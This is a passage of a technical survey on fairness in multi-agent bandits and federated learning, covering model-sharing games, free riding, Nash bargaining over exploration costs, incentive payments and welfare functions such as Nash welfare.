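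Larger sets of agents can disagree. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study agents such as hospitals that can each join a group, leave it or work alone. Each agent wants the lowest expected error for its own mean. The true means are random draws from a population with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and no agent knows whether its own mean is unusual. If a group pools by sample count, the expected squared error of agent j is

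$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\sigma_c^2\,\frac{(N-n_j)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}n_i^2}{N^2}$$

The first term is noise and the second is bias. In the bias term, $(N-n_j)^2$ comes from agent j's own distance from the population average, and the sum comes from the other members' distances. If every agent has n samples, each new member lowers everyone's error when n is below $\sigma^2/\sigma_c^2$ and raises it when n is above it.

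With agents of different sizes, the best group for one may not be the best for another. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, $\sigma^2$ is 10 and $\sigma_c^2$ is 1, two small agents have 5 samples each, and a large agent has 25:

| Groups | First small agent's error | Second small agent's error | Large agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Small agents together | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
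| Second small agent with the large one | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large agent would do best by teaming up with one small agent, but the small agent would do better with the other small one. Only the grouping in the second row is in the core, meaning no set of agents could all do better by forming their own group.

Pooling that gives all members the same estimate is called uniform federation. If all agents have the same number of samples, the core contains only the group of all agents when that number is below $\sigma^2/\sigma_c^2$, and only the arrangement where every agent learns alone when it is above. With two sizes of agent, the group of all agents is in the core if both sizes are at or below the threshold. If only the large agents are above it, Donahue and Kleinberg give an efficient way to find an arrangement in which no single agent can do better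 by moving to a group that would accept it. That arrangement can still fall outside the core, because several agents might gain by moving together.

In coarse-grained federation, each agent takes a weighted average of the group's estimate and its own, and chooses the weights. Giving the group's estimate some weight always helps, so no agent would rather be alone, but some may prefer a smaller group. When three agents have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300, a small agent's error is 0.333 alone, 0.280 in the full group and 0.278 with just the other two small agents. The large agent supplies 77% of the full group's data, so the group's estimate mostly reflects that agent's mean. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when agents come in two sizes, the core always contains either the full group or a split by size, depending on which the small agents prefer.

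Fine-grained federation lets each agent choose a separate weight for every other agent. The best weight on agent k is proportional to $1/(\sigma_c^2+\sigma^2/n_k)$. In the last example, a small agent gives the large one only 29% more weight than it gives another small agent, even though the large one has ten times as much data. This is because extra samples reduce the noise in the large agent's average but don't bring its true mean any closer to the small agent's. The small agent's error falls to 0.269. The full group is now best for everyone, since an agent can ignore any member by giving it zero weight. The full group is also the only arrangement in the core.

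These errors are averages over the agents the population might produce, and an unusual agent can have a much larger error. If the three agents in the reward table pool equal samples of A, they all estimate its mean reward at about 0.53. That is 0.27 too low for agents 1 and 2 and 0.53 too high for agent 3. Before seeing any data, agent 3 has as much reason to join as the others. After playing A a few times and getting no reward, it may want to leave a group that is stable in the model.

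### Two standards of fair error

Whether the small agent in the opening example gets too much or too little depends on why it has so few samples. A hospital may have few samples because it is poor or because it put less effort into collecting them. It seems fair to bring the hospitals' errors closer together in the first case, and to reward the hospital that did the work in the second. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, call these standards egalitarian and proportional fairness, respectively, and prove what pooling guarantees under each.

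The egalitarian standard limits the ratio between any two members' errors. If the largest member has at most $c\,\sigma^2/\sigma_c^2$ samples, this ratio is at most $2c+1$ under both uniform and fine-grained federation. The worst case is a pair in which one agent has nearly all the data. If that agent has $n$ samples, its error is about $\sigma^2/n$. The small agent's error has the same noise term plus a bias term of $2\sigma_c^2$, the expected squared distance between two agents' means. The ratio is therefore $1+2\sigma_c^2n/\sigma^2$, which is $2c+1$ at the largest allowed $n$.

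If the distance of 0.1 in the opening example is typical of the population, $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.005 and c is 1.8. The bound is then 4.6, and the actual ratio of the small agent's error to the large agent's after pooling is 4.1. Without pooling, the ratio would be 9.

The proportional standard compares the ratio of errors with the ratio of samples. An agent with a third of another's data would have three times its error, as it would if both worked alone. Under fine-grained federation the small agent's error is never more than proportional. Under uniform federation it can be, as in Donahue and Kleinberg's example of an agent with 6 samples and a larger partner, again with $\sigma^2$ = 10 and $\sigma_c^2$ = 1:

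| Larger agent's samples | Small agent's error | Large agent's error | Ratio of errors | Ratio of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 6.89 | 6.67 |

With a partner of 30 samples, both agents have the same errors as they would alone, and with a partner of 40, both would do better alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove more generally that if a small member's error is more than proportional, at least one member of the group would do better by leaving. Voluntary groups therefore always meet the standard. But the standard is weak, because a small agent meets it even when it gains nothing from the group.

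### When joining depends on who else joins

Agents may also have to pay fees, use computing time or give up privacy to take part. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an agent joins if its expected gain is at least as large as what it gives up. The gain depends on how many others join, so agents decide using a shared expectation of that number, then update it for the next round after seeing how many joined.

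In their simplest case, every agent has n samples and wants to estimate the population average instead of its own mean. The squared error is $\sigma^2/n+\sigma_c^2$ alone and K times smaller in a group of K, so membership removes a share $1-1/K$ of the error. (The formula printed in the paper gives a larger gain, which for large groups exceeds the agent's entire error alone. The argument needs only a gain that rises with K.)

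Suppose that for each of ten agents, the cost of joining a group is equivalent to 70% of the error it would have if it learned alone. A group of three removes 67% of that error and a group of four removes 75%, so every agent joins if they all expect at least four members, and none joins if they expect fewer. Both outcomes are stable, and the tipping point lies between three and four members. If a server pays four agents to join, the other six should follow without payment.

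Hu and colleagues prove that participation moves away from tipping points and towards stable levels. The cheapest way to build a large group is therefore to pay agents, starting with those whose costs are lowest, and stop once participation passes the next tipping point. The saving depends on the agents' costs, and if each further agent's cost exactly equals the gain at that group size, the server has to pay every agent in turn.

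The argument also relies on new members making the group more attractive to everyone. This condition fails when agents want to estimate their own means, as in the earlier example with 5, 5 and 25 samples. The agent with 25 samples gains from one small partner, but if the second small agent also joins, the large agent's error is higher than it would be alone.

### Exploration that costs nothing

So far we have assumed that the agents already have their samples. In a bandit problem they have to explore to get them, and the total loss depends on who explores, because the loss from a given arm varies between agents.

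When agents have different best arms, some of this exploration adds no regret. An agent that has settled on its best arm plays it almost all the time without regret, and its results can inform others about an arm they would lose reward by trying. *Exploration for Free* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formalises this for rewards with two parts: a common value of the arm, which no agent knows, and an adjustment for the agent's own tastes or circumstances, whose mean the agent knows. Each agent subtracts this mean from the rewards it observes and shares the rest, so every observation of an arm is useful to everyone.

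Only arms that are not the best for any agent cause regret that grows with ln T. For rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the lower bound on total regret is the sum of $2\ln T/\bar\Delta_k$ over those arms, where $\bar\Delta_k$ is arm k's smallest gap across all agents. If every arm is the best for some agent, total regret stays below a constant however long the run.

In the three-agent table, C is the only option that is no agent's favourite, and its smallest gap is 0.2. If each agent knew its own adjustments, the lower bound on total regret would be about 10 ln T, compared with about 35 ln T for three separate learners. This difference depends entirely on the agents knowing their adjustments.

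In the FreeExp algorithm, every agent announces the arm that currently looks best to it. Each agent then lists the other arms that might still be better for it and crosses off any that another agent has announced. If the list is empty, the agent plays its announced arm. Otherwise it plays either its announced arm or a random arm from the list, with equal probability. Because agents play their announced arms often, they quickly discover wrong choices, which matters because other agents rely on those plays.

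Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated 25 agents and 50 arms, using click rates from online advertisements. FreeExp had lower regret than a version without the crossing-off step, but a cooperative version of KL-UCB, an upper-confidence rule that measures uncertainty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, did better than both. Crossing off other agents' favourites causes mistakes early in the run, and FreeExp had not made up for them by the end. When every arm was somebody's favourite, the two methods performed about equally well. Agents may therefore get most of the benefit just by sharing data and following a good standard rule.

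### Free riding

An agent can also benefit from exploration for which another agent gives up reward. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) considers an agent that watches another learner and contributes nothing. It gives the example of advertisers who use commercial services to monitor which of their competitors' advertisements get clicks.

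If the arms have the same means for both agents, the free rider's regret stays below a constant, while the learner it watches has regret of order ln T. The learner keeps returning to every arm, so after t rounds it has played each one at least about c ln t times, for some constant c. If c is large enough, the free rider's chance of picking the wrong arm from these data shrinks so fast that its expected total number of mistakes is finite.

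The free rider may not need to see the rewards. If the other agent uses a standard UCB rule, the free rider can just copy the arm that agent has played most often. But this only works if both agents have the same favourite arm. If agent 3 copied agent 1, it would play A and get nothing.

Jung and colleagues model agents with different tastes by giving each arm a random list of features and each agent a set of weights on those features. A free rider can still keep its regret constant if its weights are a suitable combination of the other agents' weights. To do so, it must know both their weights and their rewards. If it lacks either one, it may be unable to avoid regret of order ln T.

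A simple case shows why the weights matter. A safe arm always gives a reward of zero, and a risky arm has a single feature, equal to 1 or −1. In one world, the feature is usually −1 and the watched agent prefers 1. In the other, the feature is usually 1 and the watched agent prefers −1. The watched agent gets the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds, but a free rider that prefers 1 should avoid the risky arm in the first world and play it in the second.

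### Bargaining over the cost

Even a neutral planner can leave one group with all the losses from exploration. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) study a central planner who chooses arms for people arriving one at a time from different groups, such as patients of different ages or races. In their main results, each arm has the same mean reward for every group that can use it, but the groups can't all use the same arms.

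Suppose two groups share an arm with mean 0.5. The first group also has an arm with mean 0.7, and the second has one with mean 0.9. The planner knows the means of the two unshared arms but has to learn that the shared arm is worse. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, it takes about 50 ln T plays to rule out the shared arm for the first group and 12.5 ln T for the second. Each play of the shared arm loses 0.2 if the first group makes it and 0.4 if the second does. To minimize total regret, the planner should therefore give every exploratory play to the first group, which then has the same regret as if it had learned alone.

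Baek and Farias prove that this happens under every policy with the lowest possible total regret if one group's best arm is worse than every other group's. That group gains nothing from cooperating. KL-UCB is one of these policies, so this can happen without anyone intending to exploit others. The shared arm's index rises slowly between plays. It passes 0.7 long before it could reach 0.9, so the first group plays the arm and the index falls again. As a result, the second group almost never has to play it.

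To divide the cost more fairly, they use Nash's bargaining solution. The starting point is the regret each group would have alone, and a group's gain is the reduction from that level. Nash showed that only one solution meets four conditions:

- No group could gain more without another gaining less.
- Groups in identical positions gain equally.
- Changing the units of one group's rewards doesn't change the real outcome.
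- Removing options that the groups wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

The solution maximizes the product of the gains. (Hossain and colleagues use a similar product, but of the agents' rewards from a shared choice.) If the second group takes over x ln T of the plays in the example, the first gains 0.2x ln T and the second gains (5 − 0.4x) ln T. The product is largest at x = 6.25, or one eighth of the plays. The regrets, in multiples of ln T, are:

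| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning separately | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Lowest total regret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash solution | 8.75 | 2.5 | 11.25 |

The Nash solution keeps three quarters of the possible saving, and both groups share in it. The solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's reward, so the planner doesn't have to decide whether 0.1 of reward is worth as much to one group as to another.

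Baek and Farias give an algorithm, PF-UCB, that achieves this solution in the long run. (It is unrelated to the algorithm of the same name for mixed rewards.) The algorithm keeps estimating the fair division from the data. When a group arrives and is behind on its share, the algorithm assigns it an arm that still needs exploring. Otherwise, it assigns the arm that looks best for the group.

They call the lost reduction in regret the price of fairness. They prove that with $G$ groups, the Nash solution keeps at least a share of order $1/\sqrt G$ of the largest possible reduction. This guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows, and for 100 groups it is only of order one tenth.

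The method was also tested on patient data for warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. With patients grouped by race or age, the Nash solution spread the gains more evenly than a regret-optimal policy, and total regret rose only slightly. In a live trial, spreading the gains this way would mean knowingly giving some patients worse expected treatment to spare others.

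Sometimes the groups have nothing to bargain over. If the shared arm were the first group's favourite, that group would play it anyway, and the second would learn about it without giving up any reward. The first group would gain nothing, but it would also have no loss to pass on.

### Paying agents to explore

Fairness alone won't make self-interested agents accept a planner's assignments. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a principal, such as a company testing products, that pays agents to explore. The principal wants to find the global best arm, while each agent wants to maximize its own rewards. The principal sees every play and reward but can't choose arms for the agents.

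For the first half of the run, the principal only watches. The agents need to learn about their own options, so they try every arm at least occasionally. In the second half, the principal looks at the arms that could still be best and picks the one whose group average is most uncertain. It offers the agent that has played that arm least a bonus of 1 to play it, and repeats this until only one arm could still be best.

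Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bonus covers any loss in that round. But an agent that thinks ahead might refuse, hoping to get more offers later. The principal therefore never makes another offer to an agent that refuses once, and Shi, Xu and colleagues prove that accepting is then always in an agent's interest.

The first simulation had two agents and three arms. One agent's means were 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01, and the other's were the same in reverse order, so the middle arm was the global best arm but neither agent's favourite. The principal identified it in every run with payments, but in only 53% of runs without them, even after 100,000 rounds. Most of the payments were for playing the middle arm, which gave an agent about 0.42 less expected reward per play than its favourite. This loss was less than half the bonus, but the principal couldn't have known that in advance.

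The principal needs less from each agent when there are more of them. In random problems with 30 arms and a gap of about 0.005, payments fell as the number of agents grew, and with more than 120 agents the principal paid nothing. The agents still lose reward by trying inferior arms, although they would have tried them anyway to learn about their own options.

In smaller groups, the other agents may too rarely play the arms the principal needs to learn about. For example, an efficient agent 3 would play A only about four times in 10,000 rounds.

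### False reports

If agents report their own results, an agent may gain by lying. Suppose a server asks the three agents for their average rewards and chooses one arm for all of them. If the reports are honest, it chooses C. If agent 1 reports 0.3 for C instead of 0.6, C's average falls to 0.5 and the server chooses A, whose average is 0.53. Agent 1 gains 0.2 a round and agent 3 loses 0.6. Giving every agent equal weight does not prevent such lying. Voters can misstate their preferences for the same reason.

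Research on truthful reporting in federated bandits has dealt with a different lie, about what it costs an agent to take part. In *Incentivized Communication for Federated Bandits* (2023), a server pays agents to share data when the benefit of taking part doesn't cover their costs. The method assumes agents report their costs honestly, but an agent can claim a higher cost to get a higher payment. In *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) remove this incentive with a protocol, Truth-FedBan, in which an agent's payment doesn't depend on the cost it reports. They prove that an agent does best by reporting its true cost, and that both regret and communication still grow more slowly than T.

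Second-price auctions rely on the same idea. Suppose the server accepts an agent only if it reports a cost of at most 5, and then pays it 5 whatever cost it reported. An agent with a true cost of 3 gains 2 by reporting truthfully and gains nothing if it reports 6. An agent with a true cost of 6 would be accepted if it reported 4, but it would lose 1.

This doesn't stop agent 1 from lying about C. The lie changes which arm the server chooses, which gains agent 1 0.2 a round regardless of any payment for taking part. The server can't detect the lie by comparing reports, because agents with different tastes get different rewards from the same arm. The principal in Shi, Xu and colleagues' model avoids the problem only because it sees the rewards directly.

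## One choice for everyone: maximising the sum, the product or the minimum

A server that picks one arm for three agents has to weigh their rewards against each other, even if every report is honest. It doesn't have to settle on a single arm, because it can also draw the arm at random in each round. If the policy p plays arm k with probability $p_k$, agent m's expected reward is

$$u_m(p)=\sum_k p_k\,\mu_{k,m}$$

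### Sum, minimum and product

A welfare function combines the agents' expected rewards into one number to maximise. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the rewards, egalitarian welfare is the smallest of them, and Nash welfare is their product. Some researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is the M-th root of the product for M agents. With a fixed reward table, the product and the geometric mean have the same best policy, but they differ a lot in how hard they are to learn.

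Hossain and colleagues give an example with ten agents and two arms, X and Y. Four agents get a reward of 1 from X and nothing from Y, and the other six get the reverse. If the policy plays X with probability x, the four agents expect x each and the six expect 1 − x. The sum is 6 − 2x, which is largest at x = 0, so the minority never gets anything. The minimum is largest at x = 0.5. The product is $x^4(1-x)^6$, and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

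$$\frac{4}{x}=\frac{6}{1-x}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=0.4$$

Maximising Nash welfare therefore leads to a lottery with a 40% chance of X and a 60% chance of the alternative. Over 10,000 rounds, the agents effectively share time, with about 4,000 rounds of X. If the group chooses only once, the four agents who prefer X have a 40% chance of getting everything they want and a 60% chance of getting nothing.

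All three functions belong to the family of power means, which Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, describe as the standard way to move between efficiency and fairness:

$$W_q(p)=\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m u_m(p)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

At q = 1 this is the average. It approaches the geometric mean as q approaches 0, and the minimum as q falls towards −∞. In the ten-agent example, the best x satisfies $x/(1-x)=(4/6)^{1/(1-q)}$ for any q below 1:

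| q | Welfare function | Probability of X | Total expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | | 0.31 | 5.38 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.40 | 5.20 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 5.10 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.50 | 5.00 |

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) explains why q should not exceed 1. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off agent to a worse-off one should raise welfare, and with q above 1 it can lower it. (At exactly 1 it makes no difference.)

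Maximising the sum doesn't always favour the majority. Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, describe such a case. With ten agents, one gets 1 from option X, the other nine get 0.1 each from option Y, and every other reward is zero. X has the higher total, 1 against 0.9, so maximising the sum means always choosing X, and nine agents get nothing. Maximising Nash welfare means choosing X with probability 0.1. That probability would be the same if the nine agents measured their rewards in units ten times as large.

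Manupriya and colleagues propose to maximise the sum while guaranteeing each agent a set fraction of the best reward it could get. In the 4–6 example, a guarantee of 30% for everyone leads to x = 0.3 and a total of 5.4. The fractions can differ between agents, which is useful if some have a stronger claim. But some guarantees are impossible to meet, such as any common fraction above 50% in this example. The method has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in the total reward and $T^{3/4}$ in the shortfall from the guarantees, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for each is of order $\sqrt T$, so slower growth in the shortfall may be possible.

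The minimum is also a common objective when agents take different arms. Lim, Tan and Soh (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits for Egalitarian Assignment*, give each user a separate arm in every round and maximise the smallest expected total reward, so users can take turns on the better arms. In their model an arm's expected reward is the same for every user, but taking turns would also help in the three-agent table, where agent 3 could stay on B while agents 1 and 2 alternated between A and C, averaging 0.7 each. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) looks for the assignment that is best for the worst-off agent. The agents coordinate only through collisions and never reveal their rewards, yet regret grows almost logarithmically.

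### When a single arm is the fair choice

A simple test shows whether a policy maximises Nash welfare. Take a small share ε of the probability away from the policy p as a whole and give it to arm k. Agent m's expected reward then changes by $\varepsilon(\mu_{k,m}-u_m)$, so the logarithm of the product changes by about

$$\varepsilon\left(\sum_m\frac{\mu_{k,m}}{u_m(p)}-M\right)$$

At the best policy no such change can be positive, so for every arm k

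$$\sum_m\frac{\mu_{k,m}}{u_m(p)}\;\le\; M$$

with equality for every arm that the policy uses. The condition is also sufficient, because the logarithm of the product is a concave function of the probabilities.

In the three-agent table, C gives every agent 0.6. The sum is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/0.6 = 2.67 for A, (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/0.6 = 1.83 for B, and 3 for C. None exceeds 3, so the best policy plays C with certainty. The other power means with q up to 1 lead to the same choice, because none of them can exceed the average reward, which is at most 0.6 under any policy, and they all equal 0.6 under C.

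This agreement depends on how good the compromise is. If C gave everyone 0.5 instead of 0.6, the sum for A would be 3.2, and the three objectives would lead to different policies:

| Objective | Policy | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A always | 0.80 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | A with probability 1/9, C with 8/9 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | C always | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some would object to C even in the original table, since it is no agent's favourite. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, would give each agent an equal share of the decision to use on its own favourite arm.

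Nash welfare also protects groups. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) define the core for choices that bind everyone. A group of S agents can object to a policy if some alternative would leave none of them worse off and at least one better off, even after the alternative's rewards are multiplied by S/M, the group's share of the population. A policy is in the core if no group can object to it.

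Every policy that maximises Nash welfare is in the core. To see why, take any alternative policy p′, multiply the condition for each arm by its probability under p′, and add up the results:

$$\sum_m\frac{u_m(p')}{u_m(p)}\;\le\; M$$

If a group of S agents could object by proposing p′, each member's ratio would be at least M/S, and at least one would exceed M/S. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than M, which is impossible.

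In the 4–6 example, the four agents can object to any policy that gives them less than 0.4, and the six to any that gives them less than 0.6, so the 40/60 lottery is the only policy in the core. *Fair mixing* (2017) states a related guarantee for agents who either like an arm or don't. If all members of a group like the same arm, their average reward should be at least the group's share of the population.

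The same mathematics applies to dividing a city's fixed budget between public projects. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, analyse a simple way to find the best division. In terms of arms, each agent controls 1/M of the probability and repeatedly redistributes it in proportion to the expected reward it currently gets from each arm. Starting from equal probabilities, the ten agents reach 40/60 in one step. In the three-agent table, one step takes C from 33% to 40%, and later steps take it towards 100%. Kroer and Peters prove that the error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln K)/t$.

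If some projects can absorb only a limited amount of money, maximising Nash welfare no longer guarantees a policy in the core. Kroer and Peters show how to compute a Lindahl equilibrium instead, in a reasonable amount of time. In this equilibrium, each agent faces personal prices that lead everyone to choose the same budget, and the resulting policy is guaranteed to be in the core.

### Learning the best lottery

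A learner that only looks for the best arm can't find a 40/60 lottery, however accurate its estimates are. Knowing the average reward of each arm isn't enough either, because Nash welfare depends on how each arm's rewards are spread over the agents. The learner therefore has to estimate the whole reward table.

Hossain and colleagues, who measure regret by the loss in the product, first adapt the single learner's method of exploring for an initial stretch and then committing. The learner now commits to the policy with the highest estimated product, and regret again grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Their UCB version chooses a new policy in each round to maximise

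$$\prod_m\Big(\sum_k p_k\,\hat\mu_{k,m}\Big)+\alpha\sum_k p_k\sqrt{\frac{\ln(MKt)}{n_k}}$$

where $\hat\mu_{k,m}$ is the agent's average reward from arm k so far and $n_k$ is the number of plays. The second part is a bonus for putting probability on arms that the learner has rarely tried.

The bonus has to allow for errors in the estimated product. If we correct the agents' expected rewards one at a time, each correction changes the product by no more than it changes that agent's reward, because the other factors are at most 1. So if every estimate for arm k is off by at most $r_k$, the product is off by at most $M\sum_k p_kr_k$. This suggests setting α to M, which gives a regret bound of $MK\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Errors for different agents partly cancel, which allows a second choice of α with a bound of $\sqrt M K^{3/2}\sqrt T$. Hossain and colleagues also prove that growth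 of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable.

The published proof of these upper bounds mistakenly divides by $\sqrt{T\ln(MKT)}$ near the end. Its definitions give $(T\ln(MKT))^{1/4}$ instead, and with that value the argument yields only a $T^{3/4}$ bound. The original bounds still hold. The proof requires a bound on the sum of $p_k/\sqrt{n_k}$ over all rounds and arms. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022) show in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* that the sum of $p_k/n_k$ is only of order $K\ln T$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the first sum is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$.

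The logarithm of a product of expected rewards is concave, so standard software can maximise it, but it is no longer concave if a bonus is added to the product. Jones and colleagues therefore put the bonus inside the product. Their learner raises each estimated reward by an allowance for error, up to a maximum of 1, and maximises the product of the raised rewards.

Their allowance is roughly $\sqrt{12(1-\hat\mu_{k,m})L/n_k}$, where L is a logarithmic factor, plus a term that shrinks faster with $n_k$. It is therefore narrow when the estimated mean reward $\hat\mu_{k,m}$ is close to 1. This helps because the product of many agents' expected rewards is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1, so estimation errors matter mainly where the allowance is narrowest.

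For ten agents, two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Regret bound | Value | Efficient to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB version (Hossain and colleagues) | $\min(MK,\sqrt M K^{3/2})\sqrt T$ | 894 | Not known |
| Main method (Jones and colleagues) | $\sqrt{MKT}+MK$ | 467 | Yes |
| Second method (Jones and colleagues) | $\sqrt{KT}+M^2K$ | 341 | No |

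But in the 4–6 example the best product is $0.4^4\times0.6^6$, or about 0.0012. Even a learner that always plays Y, which leaves the minority with nothing and gives the largest possible regret, has a regret of only about 12 after 10,000 rounds. The smallest of the three bounds is higher than that learner's regret until the run is longer than about 1.7 million rounds.

### Why the geometric mean is harder

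*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) instead measures regret with the geometric mean, which has the same scale as the rewards. If every reward halves, the geometric mean halves too, whereas the product of ten agents' rewards falls by a factor of 1,024. In the 4–6 example the best geometric mean is 0.51, so always playing Y now has a regret of about 5,100 over 10,000 rounds.

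On this scale, learning is much slower. For two or more agents, Zhang and colleagues give a method with regret of order $K^{2/M}T^{(M-1)/M}$, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no method can make regret grow more slowly with $T$. The regret grows as $\sqrt T$ with two agents, $T^{2/3}$ with three and $T^{0.9}$ with ten. The average regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/M}$, so halving it with ten agents takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

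This happens because the geometric mean is very steep when an agent's reward is close to zero. If one agent gets u and the others all get 1, the geometric mean is $u^{1/M}$. Its slope is $\frac1M u^{1/M-1}$, which grows without limit as u approaches zero. With ten agents, raising u from 0 to 0.001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.50 but raises the product by only 0.001. A difference too small for the learner to detect can therefore have a large effect on welfare.

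The lower bound relies on a case of this kind. Every agent but one gets a reward of 1 from every arm. The remaining agent gets a reward from only one arm, with a mean of K/T. With ten agents, K = 10 arms, T = 10,000 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1, that mean is 0.001. A learner that plays all the arms equally will see on average one reward from the good arm for this agent in the entire run, and there is a 37% chance that it will see none. Until it finds that arm, it loses about 0.10 a round in the geometric mean, or 1,030 over the run if it never finds it. Measured by the sum or the product, the loss over the run would be only 9.

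Zhang and colleagues' method is another UCB rule, with an error allowance that is narrow for averages near zero, where the slope is steep. Jones and colleagues needed the opposite. In the proof, if some agent's expected reward is very low, the geometric mean is low too, which limits the possible error. If every agent's reward is above some threshold, the slope is limited. Choosing the best threshold gives the bound. With a standard allowance, which doesn't narrow near zero, the same proof would give a bound of $T^{0.95}$ for ten agents.

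### Rewards without fixed means

Rewards may also change from round to round and have no fixed means. In this case, Zhang and colleagues compare the learner with the best single policy in hindsight and calculate welfare from each round's actual reward table. They prove that if the learner sees only the rewards from the arm it plays, regret can grow in proportion to T under any method.

Their example has two agents and two arms. Agent 2 always gets 1. Agent 1 gets 0 or 1 from each arm, following one of two patterns:

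| Agent 1's rewards from X and Y | Probability, pattern 1 | Probability, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

X gives a reward 40% of the time and Y 50% of the time in both patterns, so a learner that sees one arm per round gets the same data from each pattern. The geometric mean is $\sqrt x$ in a round when only X gives a reward and $\sqrt{1-x}$ when only Y does. The best policy therefore depends on how often each arm gives a reward alone, and it plays X 20% of the time in pattern 1 and 31% of the time in pattern 2. No policy is close to the best in both patterns, and the learner's regret is at least T/2000 in one of them. If welfare were the sum, only how often each arm gives a reward overall would matter, and always playing Y would be best in both patterns.

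This problem disappears if the learner sees the whole reward table after every round. Zhang and colleagues then get regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, however many agents there are. Their method picks the policy with the best performance on past rounds after subtracting a penalty, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. The penalty is a log barrier, $-\sum_k\ln p_k$, which grows without limit as any probability $p_k$ approaches zero.

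The log barrier suits steep welfare functions because it limits how far a small probability can move in one round. A welfare function can be steep only towards arms with small probabilities, since concavity implies that the slopes towards the arms, each multiplied by the arm's probability, add up to at most 1. This argument works for any concave welfare function that doesn't fall when an agent's reward rises, including every power mean with q up to 1.

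Full feedback can make learning faster still. If at least one agent in each round is indifferent between the arms, another method has regret of order ln T for the geometric mean. The hard case with ten arms meets this condition, since nine of its ten agents are always indifferent. That case is therefore hard because the learner sees only one arm per round.

### Choosing a lottery without a central planner

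In the settings so far, one decision-maker sees every agent's reward. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (May 2026) studies agents that can talk only to their neighbours, over links that appear and disappear. Each play gives an agent several kinds of reward, and each agent weights them in its own way. The agents play separately, but each looks for the policy with the highest Nash welfare for the whole group.

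To do this, an agent needs to know what an arm is worth to the others, which it calculates by applying its neighbours' weights to its own observations. Suppose a radio channel scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for battery life. An agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values the channel at 0.74, and can calculate that a neighbour with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would value it at 0.32. The agents average these simulated rewards with their neighbours through gossip. Each then chooses a policy with a rule like the UCB version of Hossain and colleagues.

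The model treats differences in what agents observe from the same arm as local variation and averages them out, so the agents disagree only because their weights differ. If an arm really did give one agent a worse result, averaging would hide this.

The regret bound grows as $T^{3/4}$. For comparison, the paper gives a second method that looks only for Pareto-optimal arms and has regret of order $\ln T$. An arm is Pareto-optimal if no other arm gives more of one kind of reward and at least as much of the rest. The paper attributes the difference in regret to fairness, but the second method has an easier goal, since it can play any Pareto-optimal arm and doesn't have to decide whose weights to use.

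The paper also argues that $T^{3/4}$ is unavoidable because of a sum over the rounds of $p_k/\sqrt{n_k}$, where each agent uses its own counts. The same kind of sum appears in the proof by Hossain and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues' result limits it to order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, so it doesn't explain the $T^{3/4}$. There may be another obstacle, such as agents that rarely play an arm the others need to know about, but the paper doesn't prove a lower bound.

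In simulations with four agents, five arms and two kinds of reward, the method had mostly settled on a policy within 1,500 rounds. Versions without gossip or without simulated rewards kept losing welfare at a steady rate.

### Fairness between rounds

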